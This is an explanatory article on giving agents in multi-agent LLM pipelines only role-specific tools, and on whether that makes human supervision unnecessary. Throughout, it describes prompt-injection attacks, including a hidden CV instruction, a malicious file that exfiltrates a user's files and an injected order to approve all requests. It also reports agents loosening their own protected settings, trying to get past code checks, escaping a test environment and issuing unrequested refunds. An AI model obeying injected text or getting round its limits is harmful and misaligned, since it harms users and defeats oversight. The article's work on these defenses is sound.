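# Role-limited tool access and the safety of unsupervised multi-agent AI pipelines

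## Agents, tools, roles and supervision

Role-limited tool access means giving each agent in a multi-agent AI system only the tools that its part of the task requires. An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and makes tool calls until a task is done. Several agents that pass work to one another to complete one task form a multi-agent pipeline, which a company might use to screen job applications, answer customers or repair software. Limiting tools by role applies a principle taught in computer security since the 1970s. Some designers go further and conclude that a pipeline with well-defined roles can run without a person approving its actions. Whether they are right depends on details that can be easy to miss when systems are described in terms of "agents", starting with what happens when a model uses a tool.

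### How an agent makes a tool call

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer writes functions, such as one that searches a mailbox or one that sends a message, and gives the model the name, purpose and arguments of each. A tool call is the model's request to run one of these functions with particular arguments.

*How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a cycle. The application sends the model the user's message and the tool descriptions. The model responds with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs the function, then sends back the result along with the whole conversation so far. The cycle repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool. The model never runs anything itself, and it receives each function's description and result but not its code.

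This arrangement puts ordinary software between a request and its execution, so the software can check or reject the request. It also puts whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a database row, in the same stream of text as the user's words.

### Orchestrators and the three-agent example

In most pipelines one agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request and hands parts of it to the others. Anthropic built its Research feature this way, with a lead agent that delegates to specialized subagents working in parallel. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two ways of passing work. In a handoff, a specialist takes control of the conversation and answers the user. Alternatively, a manager keeps control and calls the specialists as tools, so each specialist works as a function that takes in text and returns text.

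The two agents in the manager arrangement exchange very little. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh conversation. The parent passes it only a string of text and gets back only its final message. This keeps the parent's conversation short, but the text doesn't show the receiving agent which words the user wrote, which the orchestrator composed and which came from a web page, unless the developer builds a separate channel for that information.

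A small pipeline from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, will serve as the running example. It has three agents:

- an orchestrator with no outside tools, which can only call the other two agents;
- a database agent with one tool, `query_sql`, which runs a query on a database;
- a notification agent with two tools, `send_email` and `send_slack_message`.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe such a system formally as a set of agents, a tree that fixes which agent may call which, and a tool set *T* for each agent. Here the orchestrator has no tools (*T*₀ = ∅), while *T*₁ = {`query_sql`} and *T*₂ = {`send_email`, `send_slack_message`}. The user talks only to the agent at the root of the tree. Every other agent treats the agent that called it as its user.

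Suppose the user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack. Stripped of the particular defense that the study was testing, the run goes like this:

1. The orchestrator asks the database agent, in a sentence of plain English, for the complete applicant information.
2. The database agent writes a query that selects every row of the applicants table, calls `query_sql` and returns the rows as text.
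3. The orchestrator condenses the text into a summary: Alice Chen, machine learning engineer, five years' experience; Ben Ortiz, backend engineer, four years; Priya Shah, data scientist, six years (all fictional).
4. The orchestrator writes a new instruction for the notification agent, telling it to send this summary to Julie via Slack, and pastes the summary into the instruction.
5. The notification agent calls `send_slack_message` with Julie as the recipient and the summary as the message, and returns a confirmation.

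At step 4, text from a database became part of an instruction to an agent that can send email. Nothing goes wrong here, but Peters-Gill and colleagues later built an attack on this hand-over.

### Role limits and their origin

Role limits are rules that give each agent only the tools its role needs. In the example, they are appealing because no single agent can both read the applicants' records and send them elsewhere.

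The idea is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for protecting stored data. Levchenko (2017) still taught the list in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security. One of the eight is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

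Those claims are about less damage and lower likelihood, not prevention, and least privilege was meant to work with other principles. The same list includes fail-safe defaults (no access unless a rule grants it), complete mediation (the system checks every access to every object for authority) and separation of privilege (requiring two separately held keys is safer than requiring one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box). A pipeline can fully follow least privilege and still lack the other three.

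Role-based access control made the principle practical for large organizations to administer. According to the US standards agency NIST, commercial programs were restricting access by job role in the 1970s, each in its own way. Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed a general model in 1992, Sandhu and colleagues extended it in 1996, and it became a US national standard in 2004. In this model, a role is a collection of permissions, and users get permissions only through their roles. The benefit is largely administrative. Roles change less often than the people who hold them, so an administrator who manages roles has far less to review.

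NIST's answer to an old complaint about the model also matters for agents. A hospital may give every doctor the same role, but a doctor should open a patient's chart only if the patient is in that doctor's care. The 1992 model allows for this because it makes the role necessary for access but not sufficient, so the designer can require further conditions to be met at the moment of access.

In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) recommend giving a planning agent no tools or almost none, and giving the agent that executes the plan only the tool for its current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the executing agent should not have access to the email tool during the calculation. They treat roles as a more durable additional layer that determines which class of actions an agent may ever perform. In its security guidance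 for companies that deploy agents, Microsoft advises defining roles around small units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", instead of around teams or organization charts.

### Three places to write a limit

The sentence "this agent can only message employees" can describe three different arrangements, because the limit may be set in the prompt, in the list of tools the application offers the model, or in the credentials or gateway behind the tools.

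| Where the limit sits | What it might be for the notification agent | If the model tries to go beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction to message employees only | Nothing blocks the call |
| Tool list | Two sending tools and no database tool | The application has no database function to run |
| Credentials or gateway | A mail account that delivers only to company addresses | The mail server refuses the message |

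A model may not follow a limit written in its prompt. In its advice on stopping an agent from spawning too many subagents, Anthropic says that an instruction "only steers Claude," so developers should also set numerical caps, which the software enforces whatever the model decides. Training a rule into the model is stronger than writing it in a prompt, but the model can still break it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that such a rule holds with some probability, which changes with the input and the context. If a guard makes the right decision 99 percent of the time, an attacker can search for inputs that fall in the other 1 percent.

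In Anthropic's kit, the tool list is a real barrier, because a tool that the developer leaves off a subagent's list does not exist in that subagent's session. But if the developer omits the list altogether, even by accident, the subagent gets every tool available to subagents. A fail-safe default would give it the narrowest access instead. The list also restricts only which functions the model can call, not what it puts in them. The database agent in the example has only `query_sql`, but the model writes the query, so a query that deletes records will run if the account behind the tool has permission to delete them.

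A read-only database account prevents that deletion no matter what the model writes. A gateway can go further by letting the agent use a service without holding the key to it. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment recommends a proxy, a program outside the agent's environment that holds the passwords and keys, adds them to outgoing requests, passes only requests to approved addresses and logs everything. Microsoft says each downstream service should also check role and scope again on every call instead of relying on the orchestrator, which is the principle of complete mediation. A gateway's protection still depends on how narrow its rules are. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any address on the approved list.

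### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email, file or message that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example that would also fit the applicants' database. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. The candidate can do this without access to the system, because the system processes the text of the CV.

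Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without handling commands and data separately. Developers can help by putting markers around outside text or labeling it as untrusted, but such labels "do not create a hard security boundary," according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

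In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found direct evidence that models identify the source of a text more by its style than by its label. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages under different labels (user, tool output, the model's own reasoning), so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they then put text written in the style of a user under a tool-output label, the classifiers still identified it mainly as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent of the time where it was highest.

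Training makes models harder to fool, but a low success rate for familiar attacks is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. In another test by the same researchers, on OpenAI models from 2025, plain injected commands got an agent to upload a secret file in at most 2 percent of attempts on all but one model. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the figure to between 56 and 70 percent.

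Developers also cannot simply forbid models to act on what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarize an issue in a software project, finds that it depends on another issue, and summarizes both. This is useful, even though outside text prompted the agent to change its task. They distinguish it from an attack by where the text came from and how much the task changed, and current systems are poor at establishing the source.

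David C therefore prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy," after the confused deputy, a program led to use its own permissions for a party that lacks them. The resulting advice is to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Role limits reduce what a model can do once it has followed injected text, though they don't keep it from following that text.

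### Four degrees of supervision

At the strict end, a person approves every action, or at least every consequential one, before it happens (per-action approval). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. In the example, someone would approve the database query and then the Slack message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the usual result as approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" and stop looking closely at what they approve.

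A looser regime requires approval only for the kinds of action the designer has listed, and the software lets routine calls through. Microsoft would require approval for deletions, exports and privilege changes. Del Rosario and colleagues would require it for financial transactions, writes to a production database and important emails. The notification agent might message Julie without approval but wait for a person before emailing anyone outside the company. Anthropic also describes a variant in which the user approves the agent's whole plan at the start and can step in later.

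Under live monitoring, a person watches the run and can stop it, but doesn't approve actions in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that many people move toward this approach as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not a loss of interest in supervising, which seems fair for programmers sitting at a screen. A pipeline is harder to watch because its work no longer runs in one visible thread, and a quick action such as sending a Slack message may finish before anyone can stop it.

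Reviewing agents' actions afterwards requires records. Microsoft wants logs to show which agent acted, in what role, on which resource and on whose behalf, with identifiers that link the orchestrator's request to the tool call and its effect. Reviewers can use these logs to find a fault and prevent the next one, but they cannot undo an email that has already been sent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the tool calls it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible, giving an email to a customer as its example, but one agent in the three-agent pipeline does nothing except send messages.

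"Without constant supervision" rules out only approval of every action. The phrase covers a pipeline that stops for approval before each outside email, one that an operator watches, ready to stop it, one whose logs somebody reads the next morning, and one that nobody checks. An argument that role limits make constant supervision unnecessary may be sound for only some of these pipelines.

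## The argument that role limits make constant supervision unnecessary

A company can limit the damage an AI agent can do by supervising its actions or by restricting what it is able to do. The argument for unsupervised pipelines is that, if the restrictions are good enough, having a person approve each action adds little protection.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes a version of this argument based on experience with Claude Code. Users accepted roughly 93 percent of permission prompts, and the company has put most of its engineering effort into containment instead, using sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing network traffic. "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight," the company writes, and it offers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended.

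VirtusLab's *Enterprise-grade RBAC per agent*, a guide from a software consultancy, applies the same idea to roles through role-based access control (RBAC). An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, all within its role, "without requiring human approval for each one." The guide bases its approach on Toolshed, a server at the payments company Stripe that offers more than 400 internal tools, each with an access level. A documentation agent can read code and write documentation, a deployment agent can deploy software, and neither can do the other's job.

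Red Hat (2026), a software company, applies the argument to a multi-agent pipeline. In its example, an online shop's checkout fails at 2 a.m., and finding the cause requires performance metrics, application logs and records of past incidents. If a single agent has access to all three, one malicious log entry could give an attacker everything the agent can reach. Red Hat therefore uses three agents, each in its own sandbox with its own network rules, and an orchestrator that sees only their summaries. The sandboxes are separate because agents that share a container also share its network access, whatever their roles. Red Hat says an attacker who hijacks the log agent can search the logs but cannot reach the other systems or any outside address.

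In its strongest form, the argument starts from the premise that models will sometimes follow injected text or make mistakes, and that a tired person approving tool calls will miss some of the harmful ones. But an agent acts only through its tools, and software can make it "architecturally impossible," as Del Rosario and colleagues put it, for the agent to use a tool that its current step does not need. This limit does not weaken over thousands of calls, as a person's attention does. On this view, a designer should give each role only what it needs, check that the worst it could do is acceptable, and let the pipeline run.

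Most of the argument's supporters make exceptions. VirtusLab would have a person approve anything new agents write during a probation period, and might keep human approval for the most sensitive tools. Microsoft also keeps it for high-impact actions, as do Del Rosario and colleagues. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the most cautious official advice. It calls strict least privilege critical but advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

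### What "safe" has to mean

Role limits cannot make a pipeline safe if "safe" means that nothing goes wrong. According to course notes on computer security from UC Berkeley, least privilege can reduce the damage from a failure but does not make the failure less likely.

The argument needs "safe" to mean only that the worst case is tolerable. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains this with the example of a customer service desk. A company that lets its staff give refunds expects some customers to lie and doesn't rely on the staff to spot every lie, so its software also limits how much they can refund. With a limit of, say, $50 per customer, one liar can cost the company at most $50. A thousand liars could still cost it $50,000, so it would need a limit on the total as well.

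This meaning of "safe" is about what an agent could do, which a record of good behavior cannot settle. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, express the requirement as a relation between two sets. Simplified, it is

*effects the controls allow* ⊆ *effects the approved policy permits*.

The condition fails if the controls would let the agent email the wrong person, even if it has never done so. For the worst case to be tolerable, the policy must also permit only what the company can accept.

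Whether a loss is tolerable also depends on who bears it. The logs in Red Hat's example contain customers' card tokens and session identifiers. An attacker who controls the log agent can search all the logs, and the design still counts as successful because the attacker gets no further. Customers might object to that exposure even if the shop finds it acceptable.

### The five premises

To get from role limits to a pipeline that is safe in this weaker sense without per-action approval, a designer needs five premises:

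1. An agent can affect the world only through its tools, and software outside the model enforces the limits on those tools.
2. No call that a role may make does serious harm, whatever its arguments.
3. No agent can get another to use its tools for a purpose the user did not authorize.
4. The permitted actions of several roles cannot add up to a harm that no role could do alone.
5. People or software catch or reverse any harm that remains, without a person approving each action.

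If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. Only permitted calls take effect, whatever a hijacked or mistaken model tries to do. Those calls do no serious harm, whether made singly, in combination or on behalf of the wrong party, and someone or something deals with the lesser harm they cause. If any premise is false, serious harm can occur even when the other four are true.

**Premise 1** is the easiest to satisfy and to check. Red Hat tested it on a working cluster, where the sandbox blocked a connection that no rule permitted and allowed the same connection once the rule was in place. But a limit in the policy can fail to reach the software that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail server checks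 that credential correctly and would deliver the summary to Bob too.

The words "whatever its arguments" make **Premise 2** much more demanding. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security patches and therefore has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting evidence with the same access it uses for patching.

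Anthropic reports a case that outside researchers found in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent's sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot work without them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. Anthropic writes, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company had thought of its list of approved addresses as a list of safe destinations, but it now thinks of each entry as permission for an agent to do anything that address allows.

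Premise 2 also has to hold for repeated actions, because a hundred refunds that are each harmless may together cause harm. One way to make the premise true is to give agents only low-stakes tasks, as the Australian Signals Directorate in effect recommends. However, this rules out the most valuable uses of agents.

**Premise 3** is needed alongside the claim that no call can do serious harm, because the harm a call does often depends on who asked for it. A query that returns all the applicants' records is routine when a recruiter asks for it, but a breach of privacy when one of the applicants does. Designers usually judge how dangerous a tool is with its intended user in mind, and they need premise 3 to justify doing so.

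Red Hat's claim that the damage stops at one agent's sandbox also depends on this premise. The orchestrator reads the log agent's summary and decides what the other agents should do next. A hijacked log agent cannot open a connection to the metrics system, but it can write a summary that gives the orchestrator a reason to direct the metrics agent to act. Anthropic warns that a system may trust such a summary more than raw data because one of its own agents wrote it.

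An agent may also control access that it does not have itself. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another agent's request to read it. Someone reviewing the first agent's own permissions would see no cause for concern.

**Premise 4** can fail without an attacker or any misunderstanding between agents. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who authorizes the purchase of one item. The orchestrator delegates the purchase to two agents, each of which may buy one item. Both do, so the user ends up with two items even though neither agent exceeded its limit. The potential harm is greater when one role can read confidential data and another can publish. Microsoft warns that several "reasonable" roles can combine into a high-impact chain of actions, and recommends tools that analyze permissions in aggregate. Parisel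 likewise wants designers to review each agent's permissions together with those of every agent it can influence.

**Premise 5** is necessary because premise 2 rules out only serious harm. Suppose the screening pipeline misstates one applicant's experience every working day. No single error is a disaster, but after a year the company will have misjudged about 250 people unless somebody notices. Problems can be hard to notice. Anthropic points out that when injected text has led an agent to send data out through a permitted tool, the log records only a successful, authorized call. So a failure of premise 3 can also make premise 5 false.

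A pipeline may still be safe if a premise is false, but the designer then needs a reason other than role limits to expect safety, such as a model that is hard to fool or a person who approves certain calls.

### A favorable experiment

The best experimental support for the argument comes from *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026). Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different attack emails from a public contest to make an AI email assistant send unauthorized messages. Of these, 649 (2.8 percent) succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. They then split the agent into a reader, which saw the emails but could only store a summary, and an actor, which could send email but saw only the summary.

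Of the 649 attacks that had succeeded against the single agent, 2 succeeded against the pair. None succeeded when the reader also had to put its summary into fixed fields, such as sender, subject and action items. With the fixed fields but without the split, 92 succeeded. Most of the protection therefore came from separating the agent that reads untrusted text from the agent that can send.

However, the attack emails were written to fool a single agent, and Cheng and Tsao did not test any designed to survive being summarized and passed on. Even with the fixed fields, injected content still appeared in 63.7 percent of the summaries, although the actor agent did not act on it. The experiment also counted only unauthorized emails as failures.

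### Role limits in a six-agent pipeline

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, counted failures more broadly and measured role limits separately from other defenses. They built a six-agent pipeline to analyze companies' financial filings, with an orchestrator and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They attacked it in 14 ways, using 50 payloads (pieces of attack text) for each. When a payload failed at first, they revised it until it was better at getting past the instructions in the agents' prompts.

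The 14 attack types fall into four groups according to how the attack reaches its target:

- through what the user types, for example text that imitates a system message;
- through tool outputs, such as a retrieved document with instructions hidden in it;
- through messages between agents, such as a reply so long that it pushes the receiver's original instructions out of the text it can process;
- through the orchestrator's coordination, for example by getting it to send compliance work to the code agent.

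At first, only the instructions in their prompts protected the agents. Paul and Nandy then added four defenses, one at a time and finally all together. To limit roles, they gave each agent access tokens for its own tools and used a gateway outside the model to enforce the limits, so the retrieval agent could search documents but not run code. The other three defenses were signed messages with a record of their origin, filters on everything entering or leaving an agent, and a monitor for unusual communication between agents.

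Role limits stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool. The share of attacks that succeeded fell much less:

| Route of the attack | Attack types | Prompts only | Role limits added | All four defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 34% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 16% | 3.4% |
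| Mean, weighted by attack type | 14 | 31.2% | 26.1% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy give the 31.2 percent themselves. They give no overall figure for role limits alone, but the same weighting produces one:

(3 × 19 + 4 × 34 + 4 × 31 + 3 × 16) / 14 = 365 / 14 ≈ 26.1 percent.

Role limits alone thus prevented about one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. By the same calculation, each of the other three defenses alone brought the mean down to between 18 and 22 percent, so role limits helped least. They also had the least overhead, since they added no delay while the pipeline was running.

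Paul and Nandy report 4.2 percent for all four defenses together, but their results by category imply about 3.2 percent, whether the average is weighted by attack type or counts the four categories equally. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion that the combination works far better than role limits alone.

The absolute rates are weak evidence about current systems because the models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all date from 2024. For each attack type, Paul and Nandy reported the highest success rate among the three models, so the means combine the worst results of different models and may be higher than any one model's average. With only 50 payloads per attack type, small differences could also be due to chance. The comparison between defenses is more useful, particularly the finding of no improvement against attacks sent in messages between agents.

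### Violations that need no forbidden tool

An attack can succeed a third of the time even when the agents cannot reach any forbidden tool, because Paul and Nandy count an attack as successful if it causes a "scope violation", in which the target agent acts outside its permitted scope. They list the attacker's possible goals as extracting data, bypassing compliance checks, escalating privileges or corrupting the output that goes to other agents. An agent's scope in this sense includes the purpose of its work, which a list of tools does not specify.

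In the paper's opening example, a tool returns text that tells the compliance agent to ignore its constraints and approve all requests. The agent approves, and the orchestrator passes the approval on without checking it. Approving requests is the compliance agent's job, so limiting its tools, however strictly, would not have prevented this. Such limits would not stop attacks through messages between agents either, because every agent in a pipeline has to be able to send messages. Role limits could help only where an attack needed a forbidden tool at some point, which seems to have been true of about a fifth of the successful attacks through tool outputs.

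Paul and Nandy's claim that role limits "eliminate" privilege escalation depends on the same distinction. It holds for their tests if escalation means calling a tool outside the agent's role. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define escalation more broadly, as any action that exceeds the least privilege needed for the user's task. By that definition, a retrieval agent that fetches a confidential filing irrelevant to the task has escalated its privileges, even though its role allows it to fetch filings. Some of the violations that remained after Paul and Nandy added role limits may have been of this kind.

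Paul and Nandy do not break the violations down by type or severity, though, so the remaining 26 percent is not a rate of serious harm. A slightly distorted summary may count the same as a leaked document. A defender of the argument could accept every figure in the table and reply that most of these violations were tolerable. The experiment cannot settle whether they were, because it did not test premise 2 or premise 4. It supports premise 1, since the gateway held even when the attacks fooled the models, and it counts against premise 3, since agents could still mislead one another as often as before.

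Role limits did so much better in Cheng and Tsao's test partly because the only harmful action was sending an email, and they could assign that action to an agent that never read the attacker's message directly. A designer who mainly fears one such action can copy that arrangement. It helps much less against a false approval from the compliance agent, which has to read the documents to judge them.

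## Limiting which tools an agent has and limiting what it does with them

Paul and Nandy's gateway stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool because the models had no way around it. Premise 1 requires that agents be equally unable to bypass any other limit in a pipeline. Microsoft warns against the common shortcut of writing the limits into the prompt and trusting the agent to follow them. Experiments from 2026 compared that shortcut with a check in software.

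### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave three small or inexpensive models 200 tasks designed to get them to use a tool outside their role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to process an urgent $5,000 refund. The models could see the forbidden tools. Without instructions about which tools to use, they chose a forbidden one in 48.5 to 68.5 percent of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others, the rate fell to 4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only to 37 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

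Uppala then placed a proxy between the models and the tools. The proxy showed each model only the tools for its role and checked the role again on each call, so no forbidden call could go through. Preparing the list of tools took about 1.5 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

Prompts may work better in practice than these rates suggest, because the test forced the models to call a tool on every task. Uppala also let the models decline requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the prompt to restrain it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99 percent of these cases, while Llama made none in 13 percent. A prompt's apparent reliability can therefore come from the model, and may disappear when the developer switches to another one. A model may also act on a claim it has recognized as false. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust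 Boundary* (2026) reports that in 25 of 509 executed calls, the model stated that a claim was forged and made the call anyway, in the same response.

The wording of a prompt also matters. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) studied an agent that can edit its own configuration file, including the settings that restrict it. In one request, the agent's owner asks to reach it from a laptop on the same wifi network. The quickest solution is to change a protected setting so that the agent accepts connections from other machines, and the model gpt-5.6-luna did this in 5 of 6 runs, with no attacker involved. Hossain and Mahmud tried to prevent such changes with different prompts and with a check in the code that saves the file. The table shows how often the model succeeded in changing a protected setting.

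| Protection | Request names the setting | Request describes only a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Prompt listing the protected settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the forbidden effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Check in code | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt worked on requests that used its own vocabulary and failed on the rest. The study had only six requests of each type, each repeated several times, so the exact rates mean little. But the pattern is a problem for a designer who cannot predict how users or attackers will phrase their requests. Two models tried to get past the check in code in a combined 65 of 167 cases, and it blocked every attempt, so a lack of attempts does not explain its zeros.

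Prompts are still worth writing. According to *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), OpenAI found after agents escaped from a test environment that its usual system prompt and surrounding software can make its models more than a hundred times less likely to try to compromise infrastructure. But a rarer failure can do just as much damage when it happens.

### Tools that contain other tools

Hossain and Mahmud's check has a large gap. It covers only the tool for editing the configuration, so an agent with a command shell can rewrite the configuration file directly. Their rules even let the agent enable a shell for itself.

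The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do if one of them is a shell, which runs whatever command it receives. The coding agent in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) has four tools: `read`, `write`, `edit` and `bash`. The first three each work on a file at a given path, and `bash` is a shell. If a designer removed `write` and `edit` to make the agent read-only, it could still use `bash` to change or delete files, or to run any other program its account has permission to run.

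Broad credentials cause a similar problem, as with the database account behind `query_sql`. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found commercial products whose credentials allowed more than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading functions, which needed 32 of Gmail's operations, but it asked users for permissions covering 50, including changing and deleting emails. ChatGPT's calendar connector needed 5 operations and asked for permissions covering 12. The extra permissions do no harm if the connector's software never uses them, but they become dangerous if someone adds a tool carelessly or steals the credential.

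So premise 1 can be true, but a designer has to check it against the credentials and programs behind each tool. If a pipeline includes a shell, the designer has to treat everything the shell can reach as part of the role.

### The right tool with the wrong arguments

Suppose a support agent's job includes issuing refunds, and a fraudulent email persuades it to send one to the attacker's account. Limiting the agent's tools doesn't prevent this, because its role requires the refund tool. Preventing it requires per-call authorization, in which a system outside the model checks whether each call, with its specific arguments, is allowed at that moment.

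Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three common toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All three let the developer limit which tools an agent has. By default, none of them checks the values of a call's arguments against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails.

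LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model names and run it with the arguments the model supplies. They may first check that the arguments have the right form, but an attacker's account number would pass this check because it has the same form as a customer's. With Stripe's toolkit, a developer can restrict the agent's key and choose which actions to allow. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model specifies.

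The audit covers the defaults in particular versions of the code. Developers can add checks to all three toolkits. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine the software on Stripe's servers, which may have further protections. The finding still matters for role-limited pipelines, because a developer who has assigned tools to roles may think the toolkit also limits what agents do with those tools.

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested what this gap means for refunds. Someone asks for an immediate refund of $1,200, but the support role may refund at most $500 at a time. The agent should therefore pay nothing and refer the request to someone with more authority. Stettler and colleagues ran the test 60 times in each arrangement, using six models:

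- A single agent with every tool issued a refund in 54 trials.
- An orchestrator that could reach only a support specialist handled 54 trials correctly. In the other six, the specialist paid out $500 that nobody had asked for. No software would have stopped it from paying $1,200.
- With a $500 ceiling in software, no larger refund went through, although only one trial included an attempt to exceed it. In nine trials, the agent made an unrequested payment of $500, which the ceiling allowed.

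Role limits thus improved the agents' behavior without adding a check on refund amounts. The ceiling limited the loss but did not distinguish refunds the customer had agreed to from ones the agent had invented. Blocking the invented refunds would require another rule, such as one requiring a record of the customer's acceptance.

A similar rule worked in a later test. Company policy required the agent to offer an extension and then a service credit before it could pay a refund. With only written guidance, agents using the company's system paid too early in 5 of 30 trials. When software enforced the order, they never paid too early, and they completed about as many tasks correctly (24, compared with 25). Stettler and colleagues work for Skilder, whose product they were testing, and they used a simulation of its authorization system.

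### ScopeGate and a fraudulent payout

As a remedy, Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. It checks each tool call against a policy the operator wrote in advance, then allows or denies the call without using a language model.

The demonstration uses a merchant's payment agent. A fixed output stands in for a model that has followed malicious instructions. It asks to change the account that receives the merchant's money:

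`update_payout_account(account=acct_ATTACKER_999)`

LangChain's normal process runs this call, and the mock payment system changes the account. ScopeGate would apply five rules to the same call:

1. **The policy must list the tool.** It lists `update_payout_account`, so the call passes. A limit on tools alone would stop here and let the call through.
2. **Restricted arguments must have approved values.** The policy approves only one account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`. The attacker's account is not on the list, so ScopeGate denies the call and the tool never runs.
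3. **Any payment must be within a ceiling.** This call has no amount, but if the attacker had asked for a refund to an approved account, the amount would have to be an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling. An early version of ScopeGate checked only whether the amount was too high. The special value NaN ("not a number") is never higher than anything, so it passed until Mellafe Zuvic fixed the error.
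4. **The call must have protection against repeats.** For actions such as payments, the surrounding application must supply an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action so that a retry does not count as a new one. The model cannot supply the key itself.
5. **Anything else fails.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every check that applies, and it treats an error in the checking as a reason to refuse.

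ScopeGate blocked all of a fixed set of 48 attacks, which included misspelled tool names, invisible characters in account names and strange amounts. Mellafe Zuvic also had a model, GLM-5.2, read the reasons for each refusal and try again over 40 rounds. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. ScopeGate allowed all 10 harmless calls.

These results come from the tool's own author and involve mock payments. The attacks are useful for finding programming mistakes like the NaN error, but an attacker cannot use persuasion to make a program find an account that isn't on its list. How often ScopeGate would block legitimate work matters more in practice, and ten calls are too few to estimate it. A system that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still have about a 6 percent chance of allowing ten in a row.

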